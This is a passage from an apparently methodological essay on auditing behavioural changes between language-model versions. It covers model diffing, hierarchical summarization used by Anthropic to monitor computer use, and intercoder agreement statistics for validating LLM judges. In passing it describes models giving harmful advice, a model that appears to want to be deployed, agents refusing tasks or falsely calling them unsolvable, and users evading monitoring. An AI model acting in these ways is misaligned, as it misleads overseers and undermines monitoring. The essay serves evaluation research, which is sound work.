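The list of features limits what this method can find. Only 61,521 of the features came with descriptions, and Jiang and colleagues think this may be because Goodfire, the company that trained the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. A safety audit needs those features most. The labels can also be wrong, since a language model guesses each feature's meaning from a few examples. Missing context can cause errors too. Jiang and colleagues gave the reader only the replies. Kempf and colleagues added the prompts when they adapted the method, because "Yes, you should do it" means different things depending on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

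An auditor with access to the weights can compare the models' internal activity instead. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder, which learns one list of features for two models, and reserved parts of the list for features that only one model has. In a simulation with known differences, reserving these parts helped them find more of the real differences but usually produced more false ones too. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, which is reasonable as long as someone checks the candidate differences afterwards.

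### Summaries of summaries

Records of AI agents can be so long that a language model can read only one at a time. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a solution from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together and writes a report on the overall pattern, citing representative interactions. Anthropic built this to catch users who misuse Claude's ability to operate a computer, for instance by clicking on advertisements in bulk. The same procedure could be used on the records of two model versions.

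Anthropic's staff compared the short summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough and 98% complete enough. At that accuracy rate, a report based on 300 interactions would draw on about 12 inaccurate summaries. Sumers and colleagues found the quality of the reports harder to measure. Reviewers checked a report against the cited interactions and a random sample only when they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, so they would not catch a report that made a harmful user look harmless.

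Model comparison adds a difficulty because the designer of the short summaries must decide what to keep before knowing what has changed. Anthropic's version records what the user wanted, any effects in the real world, and details such as the languages used. If a new model version had become more flattering, the summaries could leave that out, and the comparison would miss it.

### How abstract the findings are

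The choice of design also affects how the same finding is worded. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, using both their clustering pipeline and their version of the autoencoder method. Both methods detected that the newer release made more tables. The clustering pipeline's hypothesis was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method's was that it uses more pipe (|) and hyphen characters, which mark out tables in plain text. Three language models rated how abstract each hypothesis was from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.0 for the clustering pipeline's and 1.33 for the autoencoder method's.

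Both hypotheses are true. In a direct count, tables appeared in 13.9% of the newer release's replies and 0.7% of the older one's. The hypotheses are worded differently because the methods process different units of text. An autoencoder's features respond to single tokens, so they represent a table as a series of pipes and hyphens, while a language model that processes the whole reply can recognise it as a table.

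*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) works at an even lower level, comparing the probabilities that two models give to each word of an existing text. One difference it reports is how well the models predict runs of tab characters. The comparison is precise, but how well a model predicts other people's text is weak evidence of how it would behave.

A low-level hypothesis is easy to check, but it can make the important change in behaviour easy to miss. For the Qwen model trained on risky advice, the clustering pipeline produced the plain statement that the model gives "unethical, dangerous, or harmful" advice. One of the autoencoder method's hypotheses was that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage potentially harmful actions. Someone skimming a long list could mistake this for a finding about grammar.

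A more abstract hypothesis usually contains more interpretation. The full hypothesis about tables adds that they are there "for enhanced readability, comparison, and clarity". Counting tables can't confirm that purpose. At the extreme, Kempf and colleagues cite the hypothesis that one model "produces better responses", which gives a developer nothing to act on.

Each level also reveals changes that the other misses. Only the clustering pipeline detected that the Qwen model's average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, probably because no single token marks a reply as short. Only the autoencoder method explicitly reported that the newer Gemini release used more mathematical notation. An auditor can often combine the two levels by stating the theme in abstract terms and naming the low-level feature to count when checking it.

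### What shortening can remove

A complete table of themes is too long for most readers. For the reasoning-trained model, GPT-5's table has 19 themes in 11 categories. The main text of the paper by Pope and colleagues has three points, on staying on task, on agency and oversight, and on harm avoidance and honesty. About 13 of the 19 themes match none of these points.

One of the themes missing from the three points is "Geopolitical frame shift (PRC/CCP narratives)". According to the table, the changed model occasionally uses the framing or rhetoric of the Chinese government and the Communist Party, while the base model is more centred on the United States. A developer about to train a model on the reasoning of a Chinese model would want to know this.

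The number of citations doesn't explain why the short version omits the geopolitical theme. That theme cites six hypotheses, fewer than the 11 cited by the theme about oversight, which the short version keeps. But the short version also omits a theme about avoiding made-up facts, which cites 17. Pope and colleagues call the short list abbreviated and print the full table in an appendix, but they give no rule for choosing the three points. Their short summary of the fact-editing experiment similarly omits a theme about religious preaching and hate speech that cites eight hypotheses.

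The evidence for the geopolitical theme is thin, however. Hypothesis 69, one of the theme's six, separates the two models very well, with an AUC of 0.90. (The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen output of one model scores higher than a randomly chosen output of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) But most of the hypothesis is about step-by-step reasoning, definitions and personal anecdotes. Its only Chinese element is a reference to the "Chinese Dream", a slogan associated with Xi Jinping. Because the AUC measures the whole hypothesis, it might be just as high without that reference.

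Work on other models gives a reason to investigate this theme further. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model, and in a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning from its R1 model. They could switch censorship of sensitive topics on and off by strengthening or weakening the feature. This does not confirm the theme, because Qwen3-8B had the feature without DeepSeek's training, and they did not test a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. Asking both Llama models about Taiwan, Tibet and Tiananmen Square would test the theme directly.

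Pope and colleagues also shorten the list of hypotheses using a second method, and for this one they give a rule. A program groups hypotheses whose scores rise and fall together across the same outputs. From each group it selects one that is both typical of the group and good at telling the models apart. For the reasoning-trained model, the paper prints three of these representatives, including number 69, with its reference to the Chinese Dream. Number 69's inclusion was partly luck, since the rule ignores how much a finding matters, but another person could apply the rule and get the same list.

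Shortening can also weaken a single hypothesis, and an auditor can measure the effect by retesting the short version. Pope and colleagues did this with six hypotheses about the reasoning-trained model, condensing each to a sentence. The score for hypothesis 69 fell from 0.90 to 0.75, and its short version no longer mentions China. The score for a hypothesis about the model's wish to be deployed fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Two of the six scores improved, one from 0.73 to 0.79, so shortening does not always lose information.

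In an audit, the rule for shortening the summary should consider how serious each theme is as well as how many citations it has. The auditor could list subjects of concern in advance, such as deception, political bias and hate speech, and keep every theme that touches on one of them, with a note on how strong the evidence is. The titles of the other themes would fit in a few lines below the summary.

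### Choices to fix and record

Each of these designs involves choices that can alter the themes. Fixing these choices before reading the outputs prevents auditors from adjusting them until a theme they expected appears, and recording them lets someone else repeat the analysis. The example settings below come from Pope and colleagues.

| Choice | Example setting | What is easily left out of the record |
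|---|---|---|
| Prompt bank | Persona, TruthfulQA and BOLD | The words added around each prompt, such as "Finish the following sentence" |
| Decoding settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, 112 tokens | Rounding of the weights, and any text deleted from the outputs |
| Sample size | 20 outputs per model in each context | How many times each model answered each prompt |
| Prompt wording | Content before style, at most 100 words | Instructions that change during the run, such as the list of themes to avoid |
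| Analyst model | GPT-5, version of 7 August 2025, with thinking set to high | The versions of the judge and the embedding model |
| Clustering settings | k-means with 15 groups for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD | The random seed, and any cut-off for discarding clusters |
| Shortening rule | None stated for the three-point summaries | The titles of the themes left out |

Developers do not always have to publish the choices they record. Sumers and colleagues kept the exact instructions for their summaries secret because a user who knew them could try to evade the monitoring. In such cases, a developer can still show the instructions to an outside auditor in confidence.

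The record should also state which run the summary describes. Pope and colleagues ran each comparison three times and state that their theme tables use only run 0. If an auditor summarised all three runs and published the most striking summary, readers would need to know, because that selection would favour themes that appeared by chance.

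## Calculating agreement between coders

A full record of the settings lets a second person repeat an analysis, but two people can still label the same output differently. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, argue that researchers can trust conclusions from coded text only after showing that the coding is reliable. That standard suits counts of behaviour, but not every kind of theme.

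Suppose two coders read the same 200 outputs and mark each one that endorses deception, for instance by advising a seller to hide a fault from a buyer.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| First coder: no | 6 | 180 | 186 |
| Total | 12 | 188 | 200 |

The two coders gave the same label to 186 of the 200 outputs, a raw agreement of 93%. However, 180 of those 186 were outputs that neither coder marked. Of the 20 outputs that at least one coder marked, they agreed on only six.

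### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure agreement between two coders after correcting for chance (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, *Beyond kappa*, 1999). The correction is necessary because the coders would agree on some outputs even if they stopped reading and assigned labels at random, using "yes" as often as before. Here, the first coder says yes to 7% of outputs and the second to 6%.

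- Both say yes to 0.07 × 0.06 = 0.42% of outputs.
- Both say no to 0.93 × 0.94 = 87.42%.

Their expected agreement is the sum, 87.84%. Two people who had read nothing would therefore agree almost as often as these coders did. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the coders filled:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa here is (0.93 − 0.8784) / (1 − 0.8784) = 0.0516 / 0.1216, or about 0.42. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance.

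Now suppose the same two people code a common behaviour, such as the use of bullet points. Both say yes to 93 outputs, both say no to 93, and each says yes to 7 that the other rejects. Raw agreement is again 93%, but each coder says yes half the time, so expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.43 / 0.50 = 0.86.

Kappa can also rise when two coders differ more in how often they use a label. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares pairs of coders who agree on 60 of 100 items. In one pair, the coders say yes to 60 and 70 items, and kappa is 0.13. In another, they say yes to 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. The larger difference in their rates lowers expected agreement, which raises kappa. An auditor would have little reason to prefer the second pair, because the reported rate of the behaviour would depend heavily on which coder did the work. Readers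 can see this difference in the table of counts but may miss it if they are given only kappa.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

The coders disagreed on 14 of the 200 outputs, so observed disagreement is 7%. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from the pool of all 400 labels will differ. The pool contains 26 yeses and 374 noes, so this chance is 2 × 26 × 374 / (400 × 399), or about 12.2%. Alpha is 1 − 0.070 / 0.122, or about 0.43.

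Alpha is almost the same as kappa here because the two coders used the label at similar rates. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each coder's own rate, while alpha uses the pooled rate, which treats the coders as interchangeable. The pooled rate makes more sense for most audits because the auditor wants labels that don't depend on who supplied them.

Alpha also handles more than two coders and missing labels, which Cohen's kappa, in its original form, does not. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through data from four coders and 12 items, with 7 of the 48 possible labels missing. The method compares every pair of labels within each item. If three coders label an output yes, yes and no, one of the three pairs matches. The pairs are weighted so that each output counts in proportion to its number of labels. An output with only one label has no pairs,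 so it is excluded.

Missing labels are common, perhaps because a third coder had time for only half the outputs. In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) deleted labels at random from simulated data and found that alpha stayed within 1% of its true value even when half the labels were gone. This is reassuring only when the gaps are unrelated to the outputs. If coders skip the outputs they find hardest, the remaining labels will overstate agreement, and alpha cannot correct for that.

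The other advantage is that alpha can give partial credit for near misses. Suppose coders rate how strongly each output endorses deception, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (urges the user to deceive). A coder who chooses 4 when a colleague chose 5 has disagreed less than one who chose 1. There are three common ways to count such disagreements:

- **Nominal:** every mismatch counts the same, as for unordered categories.
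- **Ordinal:** the size of a mismatch depends on how many of the labels fall between the two ratings, so the numbers serve only as ranks.
- **Interval:** a mismatch counts as the square of the numerical difference, so 1 against 5 weighs 16 times as much as 1 against 2.

In Krippendorff's example, the same labels give an alpha of 0.74 when treated as nominal, 0.82 as ordinal and 0.85 as interval. An auditor who tried all three and published the highest could make mediocre agreement look good, so the plan should specify which one to use before coding starts. For a severity scale, ordinal alpha is usually safest, because nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

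Fleiss' kappa also handles three or more coders. Its observed agreement is the average share of coder pairs that agree on an item, and its expected agreement comes from the pooled labels. Zapf and colleagues prefer to call it Fleiss' K because it generalises an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. With complete data it hardly differs from alpha (both are about 0.42 on the deception example). With missing labels, the analyst has to discard every incomplete item, which made Fleiss' K wrong by more than 20% in the simulations with half the labels missing. There is little reason to choose it for a new audit, but it is common in published work.

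### Why rare behaviours get low scores

Raw agreement is close to useless for rare behaviours, and many of the behaviours that worry safety teams are rare. Artstein gives an extreme case from a project in which annotators looked for passages about renaming genes. Only about 200 of more than 19,000 tokens were in such passages. If two annotators had each marked 200 tokens with no overlap, they would still have agreed on about 98% of the tokens.

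Kappa exposes this failure, but many researchers distrust it for rare categories because it can be low when raw agreement is high. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this as a paradox in 1990. Critics usually object that kappa depends on how common the behaviour is (its prevalence) as well as on how well the coders work.

Kappa can be much lower for a rare theme than for a common one, even when the coders are equally accurate. Shankar and Bangdiwala examine, among other cases, coders who correctly mark 95% of real instances and correctly pass over 95% of everything else. If two such coders read 1,000 outputs and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of the outputs, however many endorse deception. Kappa is 0.81 if 500 outputs endorse deception, but 0.25 if only 20 do.

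The lower kappa reflects a real problem, because the coders' skill, though unchanged, is no longer good enough for the task. When 20 of the 1,000 outputs are real instances, each coder finds 19 of them but also marks 49 of the other 980 by mistake, so 72% of the 68 instances the coder reports are wrong. A summary based on either coder would put the rate of deception at 6.8% when it is really 2%.

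Prevalence makes kappas hard to compare. Coders might get a kappa of 0.81 for bullet points and 0.25 for deception even if they are no worse at recognising deception. Likewise, if the changed model endorses deception ten times as often as the base model, coders of constant skill will usually get a higher kappa on its outputs. Zapf and colleagues say more generally that coefficients may not be comparable across studies.

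### Gwet's AC1

Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient called AC1 to fix this problem with kappa. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet attributes the problem to kappa's assumption that coders might be guessing about every item, and argues that real coders guess only in hard cases and have good reasons for their labels in easy ones. The criticism is reasonable, because most of the 180 outputs that neither coder marked were probably about something harmless, and the coders could reject them without guessing.

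Gwet's AC1 corrects only for guesses. Nobody observes how many items the coders guessed about, so the formula estimates this from how they split their labels between yes and no. If the split is even, it treats all the labels as possible guesses, and the estimate falls as the split becomes more uneven. In the deception example, the average rate of yes is 6.5%, so the estimated share of guesses is 4 × 0.065 × 0.935, or about 24%. A guess between two labels matches another guess half the time, so chance agreement is about 12%. AC1 is then (0.93 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12), or about 0.92, which is more than twice kappa.

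Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that this 12% is the probability that two independent coders would disagree. Apart from rounding, it is also the expected disagreement in the calculation of alpha above. As a behaviour gets rarer, this probability shrinks, so AC1 rises for a fixed level of raw agreement, whereas kappa falls.

Changing the example shows the consequence for safety work. If the first coder still said yes to 14 outputs and the second to 12, but never to the same output, they would agree only on the outputs where both said no.

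| Both yes | First only | Second only | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Positive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 180 | 93% | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 93 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 93% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 0 | 14 | 12 | 174 | 87% | −0.07 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 6 | 8 | 6 | 1,980 | 99.3% | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.46 |

AC1 is still 0.85 when the coders agree on no instance of deception, about the same as for the coders who agreed on 93 uses of bullet points. Vach and Gerke give a similar example with a frequently used label, in which AC1 is 0.76 even though agreement is as low as it can be given how often each coder uses the label.

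Shankar and Bangdiwala, by contrast, consider kappa's behaviour a defect. They recommend another coefficient, Bangdiwala's B, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when most items fall into one category. B is 0.92 on the deception example, and still 0.86 when there are no shared positives. An auditor who wants a number close to raw agreement can report raw agreement. A safety team needs to know whether two people would pick out the same deceptive outputs, and neither AC1 nor B measures this.

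Positive agreement is the share of all yes labels that the other coder matched. Here it is 2 × 6 / (14 + 12), or 0.46. The same measure for no labels is 0.96. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting both numbers in 1990 as their answer to the paradox. Positive agreement is not corrected for chance, but a correction would make little difference for a rare behaviour, because coders who marked 7% and 6% of outputs at random would reach only about 0.06.

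The last row of the table adds 1,800 harmless outputs that neither coder marked. Raw agreement and AC1 rise towards 1, although the coders are no better at recognising deception. Positive agreement stays the same, and kappa gets closer to it. So for rare behaviours, kappa is close to positive agreement, which is a good reason to keep using it.

An auditor should publish all four cells of the table along with the positive agreement and kappa or alpha. The table takes up one line, and anyone who prefers another coefficient can calculate it from the cells.

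### How much agreement is enough

The most familiar labels come from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977), which calls a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch needed consistent words for discussing one example, in which two neurologists reviewed patients' records for multiple sclerosis and chose the same diagnosis for fewer than half. They describe their divisions as "clearly arbitrary" and give no reason why 0.61 should be good enough for any purpose. They also devised the labels for kappa, and Vach and Gerke object to researchers who apply them to AC1. Under AC1, the deception example would be labelled "almost perfect".

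Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.80. He also says that the standard should depend on how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be, and should be much higher when lives are at stake than in exploratory research. Auditors tend to use his cut-offs without considering those consequences. *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, from the maker of the qualitative analysis program ATLAS.ti, lists 0.900 as a third possible minimum.

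With the total still at 26 yes labels across the 200 outputs, alpha is 0.84 if the coders share 11 positives and dispute 4, which passes the stricter cut-off. If they share 9 and dispute 8, alpha is 0.67, which just passes the looser cut-off even though nearly half of the outputs that either coder marked are in dispute. A research team might accept that for a first look at a topic, but a safety team that needs to know how often a model endorses deception probably shouldn't.

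A better test is whether the disagreement could change the decision. In the original example, both coders marked 6 outputs (3%) and at least one coder marked 20 (10%). If the team would restrict the model at a rate above 5%, the decision depends on how the disputed outputs are counted, so the team needs a clearer definition before it can act. If the limit is 20%, even the highest count is well below it, and an alpha of 0.43 doesn't affect the decision. If a single confirmed case would be enough to stop a release, someone should read all 20 marked outputs carefully, because a coefficient can't confirm individual cases.

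Comparisons between models need one more check because coders, like a judge, can make most of their errors on one model's outputs. If the eight outputs marked only by the first coder all came from the changed model, that coder would report a much larger increase in deception than the second. Auditors should publish a separate table for each model, even if they calculate one coefficient for the whole set.

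### Putting an interval around the coefficient

The kappa of 0.42 comes from one sample of 200 outputs, and another 200 would give a different figure. A bootstrap estimates how different. Zapf and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Draw 200 outputs at random from the original 200, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep both coders' labels attached to each output.
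2. Calculate kappa for the new set.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

For the deception example, the interval runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, which spans "slight" to "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The bullet points have the same number of outputs and the same raw agreement, but their interval runs only from about 0.79 to 0.93. The deception interval is wider because the coders share only six positives. In 95% of the resampled sets, that number falls between about 2 and 11, and kappa changes with it.

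To narrow the interval to about 0.10 either side, the coders would have to read around 1,250 outputs, assuming the same rates. ATLAS.ti's rule of thumb gives a similar figure. Under that rule, there should be enough coded material for coders to agree on a code at least five times by chance, which takes roughly 1,200 outputs if one coder marks 7% of them and the other marks 6%.

Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broad automated search first and having people review the cases it flags, along with a sample of those it does not. This yields more positives with much less reading, but the reviewed sample then contains a far higher proportion of deception than the model's ordinary output. As the example of coders with 95% accuracy showed, that difference alone can raise kappa from 0.25 to 0.81. The auditor should either report the flagged and unflagged outputs separately or weight them back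 to their original proportions before calculating anything.

Several technical choices can make an interval too narrow. Some software still uses a formula for the variance of Fleiss' kappa that Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, shows to be invalid for confidence intervals. When Zapf and colleagues tried Krippendorff's own bootstrap for alpha on simulated sets of 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only 60% of the time. Their simpler version, listed above, came close to 95%, but they tested it with categories whose probabilities ranged from 10% to 50%. Those tests don't show that it works equally well for a behaviour in 6% of outputs, let alone one in a thousand.

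When bootstrapping a confidence interval for agreement, the auditor should resample whole prompts instead of single outputs, because several outputs often come from the same prompt, as with TruthfulQA, and they are not independent evidence about the coders. If the coders never mark the same output as positive, no resampled set will contain a shared positive either, and the bootstrap will give a misleadingly tight interval around zero. The auditor should then collect more outputs.

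Even a correct interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of outputs, not for how much the result would change with two other coders.

### The order of work

The coefficient means little unless the coders worked in the right order. They start by defining the unit, the piece of text that gets one label, such as a sentence, a whole output or the complete record of an agent's task. If the unit is a sentence, two coders who notice the same deceptive advice may mark neighbouring sentences and count as disagreeing. With a long record, they may agree that it contains deception but have different passages in mind. The reply is the natural unit for a claim about what share of a model's replies endorse deception.

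The coders then train on practice outputs that will not count towards the result. They apply the codebook entry, compare their labels and ask about anything unclear. To meet Halpin's objection, at least one of them should be someone who did not write the codebook.

In the real test, each coder works alone on outputs in random order, without knowing which model wrote them. Dubois and colleagues add that coders should not know what result the researcher expects. A coder who has heard that the changed model is deceptive will find more deception in any output that seems to come from it.

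The auditor calculates agreement as soon as both coders finish labelling, before they discuss the labels. Once they discuss the 14 disputed outputs, they will probably settle all of them, which would raise agreement on the 200 outputs to 100%. That figure would not be evidence of how they would label the next 200. The auditor should also calculate agreement separately for each code. An average of 0.80 across ten codes could include 0.42 for deception, and deception may be the only code that the safety team cares about.

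The coders can then look at their disagreements, which are often more useful than the coefficient. Suppose five of the eight outputs that only the first coder marked are stories in which a character lies and gets away with it, and the codebook doesn't mention fiction. The coders might exclude stories unless the narrator recommends the lie. If the disagreements have no such pattern, the code may be too broad, and splitting it into "recommends deception" and "excuses deception" could help more than a longer definition.

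Coders need to test a revised codebook on fresh outputs. They wrote the new exclusion to fit the old disagreements and can remember how they settled them, so their agreement on the same 200 outputs will almost certainly improve. Dubois and colleagues made a similar mistake in their worked example when they refined their definition of an indirect refusal after reviewing an automated detector's results, then compared the detector with the same validation set again. If the fresh test goes well, the coders can divide the remaining outputs between them. They also have to recode everything they labelled under the old definition, or the final count will mix two meanings of "endorses deception".

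## Checking a language model's coding against people

In a large model comparison, a judge model does most of the labelling, so the auditor has to check whether it applies the codebook as careful people would.

### Drawing the validation set

A validation set is a sample of outputs that people label so that the auditor can compare the judge's labels with theirs. Dubois and colleagues, who include staff of the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation group METR, advise running the judge first and drawing a stratified sample from its results. This means dividing the outputs into groups, for example by the judge's label and confidence, and sampling from every group so that small groups get enough examples. In a model comparison, the auditor should also sample each model's outputs separately. The sample has to include outputs the judge did not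 flag, because any instances it missed are among them.

Suppose a judge reads 10,000 of the base model's outputs and flags 800 (8%) for endorsing deception. People then label 200 of the flagged outputs and 200 of the rest.

| | All outputs | Labelled by people | Real instances found | Scaled up to all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 200 | 80 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 9,200 | 200 | 1 | 46 |

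The auditor wants to know the judge's sensitivity, the share of real instances it flags, and its specificity, the share of all other outputs it does not flag. Calculated directly from the 400 labels, sensitivity is 99% (80 of 81) and specificity is 62% (199 of 319). Both figures are badly off because flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only 8% of the full set. After the flagged and unflagged groups are scaled up to their sizes in the full set, sensitivity is 87% (320 of 366) and specificity is 95%.

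The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on one output. It would have been 100% if people had found no real instances among the 200 unflagged outputs, and 70% if they had found three. For a rare behaviour, much of the labelling effort should therefore go into unflagged outputs, especially those the judge classified with low confidence.

The people who label the set should work blind, as human coders do, and should not see the judge's labels. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful person enough for objective features, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but want several for subjective ones, such as tone or harmfulness. The auditor then uses kappa or alpha to calculate agreement between each pair of people, and between the judge and each person, on the same outputs. Agreement between people is the benchmark for the judge. A judge that reaches a kappa of 0.5 with each person is doing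 badly if the people reach 0.9 with each other, but about as well as anyone could expect if they reach 0.55.

Nobody has a good rule for how large a validation set should be. Dubois and colleagues found the choice difficult and settled on a quarter of their data. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* advises deciding at the start what the labels are for, since their purpose determines how strong the evidence for them must be. A rough count that helps a team choose its next experiment needs less checking than a rate in a safety report.

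A validation result applies only to the judge and rubric that produced it. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole check whenever the judge model changes. The check also needs repeating when the rubric changes. They recommend putting every refinement of a definition in the rubric, not just in the judge's prompt, so that people and the judge apply the same definitions.

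### An easy case and a harder one

Dubois and colleagues illustrate their advice with AI agents that attempted cybersecurity challenges and sometimes refused. The judge classified each record as showing no, partial, indirect or persistent refusal. On 400 records, it achieved an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting whether the agent refused at all. (F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and its maximum is 1.) It chose the right category 99% of the time, making about four mistakes.

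Refusal is easy to code because the agent usually writes that it won't continue or visibly stops working on the task. One researcher therefore labelled the whole validation set, so there is no figure for agreement between people. Dubois and colleagues also name GPT-5 as the judge in one sentence and credit Sonnet 4 with the score in the next, so it is unclear which model they validated. While reviewing the results, they noticed agents that gave up by claiming the task was unsolvable, which the definition of indirect refusal did not mention. The judge's high score can't rule out such gaps, because the researcher and the judge used the same definition.

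Pope and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a harder task. In some experiments, they instructed a model to adopt a persona, such as a believer in Hinduism, and the judge had to decide whether each hypothesis described that persona. Some hypotheses described only a related trait, so a coder had to decide how close a match had to be to count. Two of the researchers independently labelled 60 hypotheses, 30 that the judge had accepted and 30 that it had rejected.

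| Pair | Same label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First person and second person | 46 of 60 | 0.55 |
| Judge and first person | 50 of 60 | 0.67 |
| Judge and second person | 46 of 60 | 0.53 |

The judge and both people agreed on 41 of the 60 hypotheses. The counts in the table imply that, on the other 19, the judge was the odd one out five times, the first person five times and the second person nine times. Pope and colleagues conclude that the judge disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. That conclusion is fair, but 60 hypotheses are too few to establish much more. The 95% interval around a kappa of 0.55 runs from about 0.34 to 0.76, so the judge could be noticeably better or worse than a person.

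### What "as good as people" means

When people agree with each other only moderately, a judge can match them and still make many mistakes. Suppose each hypothesis has a right answer, with yes and no about equally common, and two people make independent mistakes at the same rate. If they agree on 77% of hypotheses, each is wrong on about one in seven, and an equally accurate judge would be wrong just as often.

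Whether that matters depends on how the auditor uses the labels. Pope and colleagues counted a run as successful if at least one of up to 35 hypotheses matched the persona, and every run succeeded. But if the judge wrongly accepted 10% of non-matching hypotheses, 35 such hypotheses would produce at least one false match 97% of the time. The success of every run is therefore weak evidence by itself. They also found that an average of 65% of the prompt groups produced a match, which is much stronger evidence because a 10% error rate could not explain it.

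The people may also have disagreed because the question had no definite answer. For example, it is unclear whether a hypothesis that the changed model respects tradition matches the persona "willing to defer to authorities". Replacing the judge won't settle such cases, so the codebook needs a rule for what counts as a match.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison with people into a statistical test with a yes-or-no answer. The test requires at least three people to label the same 50 to 100 outputs, whereas Pope and colleagues had two.

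1. Leave out one person. For each output, work out what share of the remaining people chose the same label as the judge, and what share chose the same label as the person left out.
2. Count how often the judge does at least as well as that person, and how often that person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's figure is significantly higher than the person's figure minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the lower cost of the judge.
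4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
5. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge and the first person tie on 84 of 100 outputs, the judge does better on 9, and the person does better on 7. The judge then does at least as well on 93% and the person on 91%. This two-point lead could easily be chance, so the judge doesn't win without an allowance. An allowance of 0.1 lowers the figure it has to beat from 91% to 81%, and it wins comfortably.

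The allowance can therefore decide the result. When Calderon and colleagues varied it, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset at allowances above 0.3, and nearly every model failed at allowances below 0.05. They suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for people with some training and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. A safety audit should not tolerate more errors just because experts are expensive, so an auditor should choose a small allowance in advance and publish it.

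The test has a more serious problem with rare behaviours. Suppose 3 of 100 outputs endorse deception and all three people mark exactly those. A judge that never flags anything ties with each person on 97 outputs and loses on 3. It is only three percentage points behind, so it passes even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can pass by always giving the most common label, and propose weighting the outputs so that each label counts equally. This judge would then score 50% against each person's 100% and fail. But the three outputs that endorse deception would carry half the total weight, so a dependable result needs many more examples of the behaviour.

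They tried the unweighted test with six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one style of prompt. Results also varied within datasets. With images of skin lesions, every model passed on features related to colour, but the models struggled with shape. An auditor should therefore test a judge on each code separately, as they would test human coders.

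*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that also works when different people have labelled different outputs. A program repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the fall in alpha is reliably less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 minus the people's own alpha). In the deception example, the judge that never flags anything would fail, because it would lower alpha from 1 to about 0.49.

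With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%) passed. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each pair raised this to 95 (47%), although some of the extra passes may be luck, since each pair had several chances. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method. Current models can fail even on a task where people almost always agree. On the Loneliness dataset, the people's alpha was 0.90, and no model kept it above 0.61.

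There is some evidence that the test identifies judges at least as accurate as the average person. On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that met this standard passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough for the test. They advise against using it when human alpha is below 0.2, because the permitted loss grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Tests of this kind cannot detect mistakes that the judge shares with the people.

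### Why a second judge is weak evidence

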